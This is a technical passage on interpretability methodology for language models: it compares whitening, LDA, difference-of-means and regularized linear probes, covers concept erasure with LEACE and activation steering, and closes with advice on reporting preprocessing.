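$$\Delta^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} x = \big(\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\Delta\big) \cdot \big(\Sigma_W^{-1/2}x\big) .$$

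The right-hand side shows that this is equivalent to whitening both the vector and the difference, then taking their inner product. The method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which dates from 1936. Marks and Tegmark prove that it finds the same direction as logistic regression when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. Like an ideal linear probe, it gives the same result after any invertible linear map. The plain difference lacks this property. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the LDA direction and the plain difference agree if both classes have the same spherical covariance, which is isotropy in the strict sense within each class.

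The size of the gain varies a great deal. Sadeghi and Becker tested a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta ,$$

which runs from LDA at small $\lambda$ to the plain difference at large $\lambda$. In Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had a $\lambda$ close to the average variance and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), where the task was to detect harmful prompts, LDA gained less than a point of F1.

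*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari et al., 2026) compares four probes that predict whether a model's own answer is right. On Gemma 2 2B, with validation data from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, the plain difference on raw vectors reached an AUROC of 0.657, logistic regression on standardized vectors 0.728, LDA 0.767 and a small neural network 0.814. The probes ranked in the same order on Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Both the method and the scaling changed between the first two probes, so the comparison does not show how much of that gain came from scaling.

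The correction can also fail on new data. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the Qwen probes to PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, the plain difference scored 0.672 and LDA only 0.595. The covariance matrix describes the training data, so a correction based on it can be wrong for other datasets. Marks and Tegmark used the uncorrected direction on new datasets for this reason. PopQA's labels were also unusual, because the models often asked for clarification and the scoring counted this as a wrong answer.

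With few examples, the covariance estimate needs shrinkage, which mixes it with a multiple of the identity matrix. Qu compared this with two simpler methods on Banking77, a set of customer requests in 77 categories, using five examples per category. Nearest centroid assigns a vector to the class with the closest mean.

| Method | BGE-large | E5-Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 0.846 | 0.602 |
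| Linear probe, tuned penalty | 0.854 | 0.720 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.821 | 0.760 |

LDA with shrinkage beat both alternatives in all 16 combinations of dataset and sample size on E5-Mistral, but did worse than nearest centroid in all 16 on BGE-large. Qu did not measure the geometry of either model, but Parupudi found a single dimension of E5-Mistral with more than 1 per cent of the variance, which may be why distances work so poorly on that model. The advantage of whitening over nearest centroid shrank as the number of examples grew.

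### What the weights of a probe mean

Scale matters even more when researchers interpret a probe's weights. Some rank individual dimensions, or neurons, by the size of their weights to find out which ones encode a property. If two equally informative dimensions have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10, an unpenalized probe gives the first a weight 100 times as large, although both contribute equally to the score. A strong penalty on weight size can reverse the order. Multiplying each weight by its dimension's standard deviation corrects for the difference in scale but not for the penalty's effect, so standardizing the dimensions before training is better.

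When dimensions are correlated, a probe can give a large weight to one that carries no information about the label, and rescaling does not fix this. Suppose one dimension contains a signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so both get weights of equal size. Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for brain imaging and recommended multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which gives zero for the noise dimension in this example. Sadeghi and Becker show that the same step turns an LDA direction back into the difference of means. A single dimension can carry a label, as Rudman and colleagues showed for fine-tuned GPT-2, but the direct evidence for that is how accurately the dimension predicts the label by itself, which does not depend on its scale.

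Angles between probes also need careful interpretation. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that difference-of-means vectors for six properties in a large Qwen 3 model mostly shared one component, apparently a signal that someone had modified the prompt. The weights of trained probes, however, were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of at most 0.15. The probes therefore used different directions to read the six properties, but this is weaker evidence that the model represents them separately. A probe tends to cancel what the properties have in common, and rescaling the dimensions changes the cosines between probes but not their predictions.

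### Whitening in concept erasure

Researchers also remove a property from vectors to see whether a model depends on it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when all the classes have the same mean vector. Their method makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. It centres and whitens each vector, finds the part that correlates with the labels, undoes the whitening for that part and subtracts it. For two classes, with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ the mean and covariance matrix of all the vectors, this becomes

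$$x' = x - \Delta \, \frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta} .$$

The fraction uses the covariance-corrected direction to measure how strongly the vector shows the property. The method then subtracts that amount along the difference of means.

An ordinary projection also makes the means equal, by deleting everything along $\Delta$, but it can change the vectors much more than LEACE does. With the measured difference of (2, 6) from the earlier example, the projection would delete 90 per cent of the total variance, because $\Delta$ points mostly along the rogue dimension. LEACE would change the vectors by an average squared distance of only about 2 per cent of the total variance.

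Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier method that ignores correlations between dimensions. Predicting each token from its frequency alone gives a loss of 2.90, so the model did worse after SAL than it would have with no context. SAL also lacks a bias term, so it shifts the mean, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two faults. Even with LEACE, the loss in Pythia-12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20, above that model's frequency baseline of 2.66.

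*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that projecting out the difference of means is equivalent to LEACE when the vectors have zero mean and identity covariance. Raw activations in an anisotropic layer meet neither condition. LEACE makes the class means equal, but *MANCE* (2026) points out that the classes may still differ in their covariance, which a nonlinear probe can detect. It proposes removing the two directions where this difference is largest.

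### Centering and steering

Researchers usually steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its vectors as it runs. If the direction is a difference between two means, centering the vectors doesn't change it, because the common mean cancels. Centering matters when the direction is the average of one set of examples, because in a narrow cone that average is mostly the shared offset.

The mean also matters when the intervention deletes a direction instead of adding one. Suppose the vectors have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1 along a unit direction $s$. Setting that component to zero moves a typical vector by 20 standard deviations, into a region where the later layers have rarely or never received inputs. Subtracting the mean before deleting the component, then adding the mean back, sets the component to 20 for every vector. This removes the differences between vectors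 along $s$ but keeps the offset. LEACE's formula includes this step.

A direction that works well as a probe may not work well for steering. Marks and Tegmark pushed Llama 2's activations along probe directions and measured how far this made the model treat false statements as true, on a scale where 1 means as confidently as it treats true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. The comparison favours the difference of means, because they scaled each push to raise the probe's score for the average false statement to that for the average true one. This makes each push as long as the projection of $\Delta$ onto its direction, which is longest for the difference of means.

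Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions more fairly by choosing push strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probe direction still had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of the difference of means for truthfulness, but the two were about equally effective for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker scaled each push to the length of the vector, which an offset or rogue dimension can inflate, and had to use strengths for Gemma that were a tenth of those for the other models.

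### Low scores and how to report preprocessing

A low probe score can mean that the property is absent, but in an anisotropic space the probe may have missed it. Accuracy on the training data helps to tell these cases apart. If training accuracy is also low, the penalty may be too strong or the training too short, and one should standardize the vectors and tune the penalty before concluding anything about the model. If it is high but accuracy on new data is low, the likely problem is too few examples or a feature that doesn't generalize. The property may also lie in discarded components. The language probes of Holmström and colleagues, for example, failed on the main components and succeeded on the rest.

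The property may also be present in a form that no linear probe can read. Bhandari and colleagues trained a neural network on hundreds of thousands of examples, and it beat LDA by 0.05 to 0.10 on new TriviaQA questions. With only 300 examples, nonlinear probes mostly did worse than linear ones in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), so a nonlinear probe's failure on a small dataset is weak evidence about whether the property is present.

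Readers can judge a probe score only if they know how the researchers prepared the vectors. A report should name the layer and the token positions, say whether the first token was included, and give the exact transformation and the data used to fit it. Researchers should compute the means, standard deviations and covariance matrix from the training split alone. The report should also give the regularization penalty, the range of penalties tried and the score of a baseline that always makes the same prediction. For a probe on raw vectors, it should include the average variance per dimension, because the penalty is hard to interpret without it.

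Data from several models or sources need another precaution, because a probe may identify the source by its scale or offset instead of detecting the property. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) therefore standardized each model's hidden activations separately, with both honest and manipulated examples in the data from each model. It then standardized all the features together, using only the training split.
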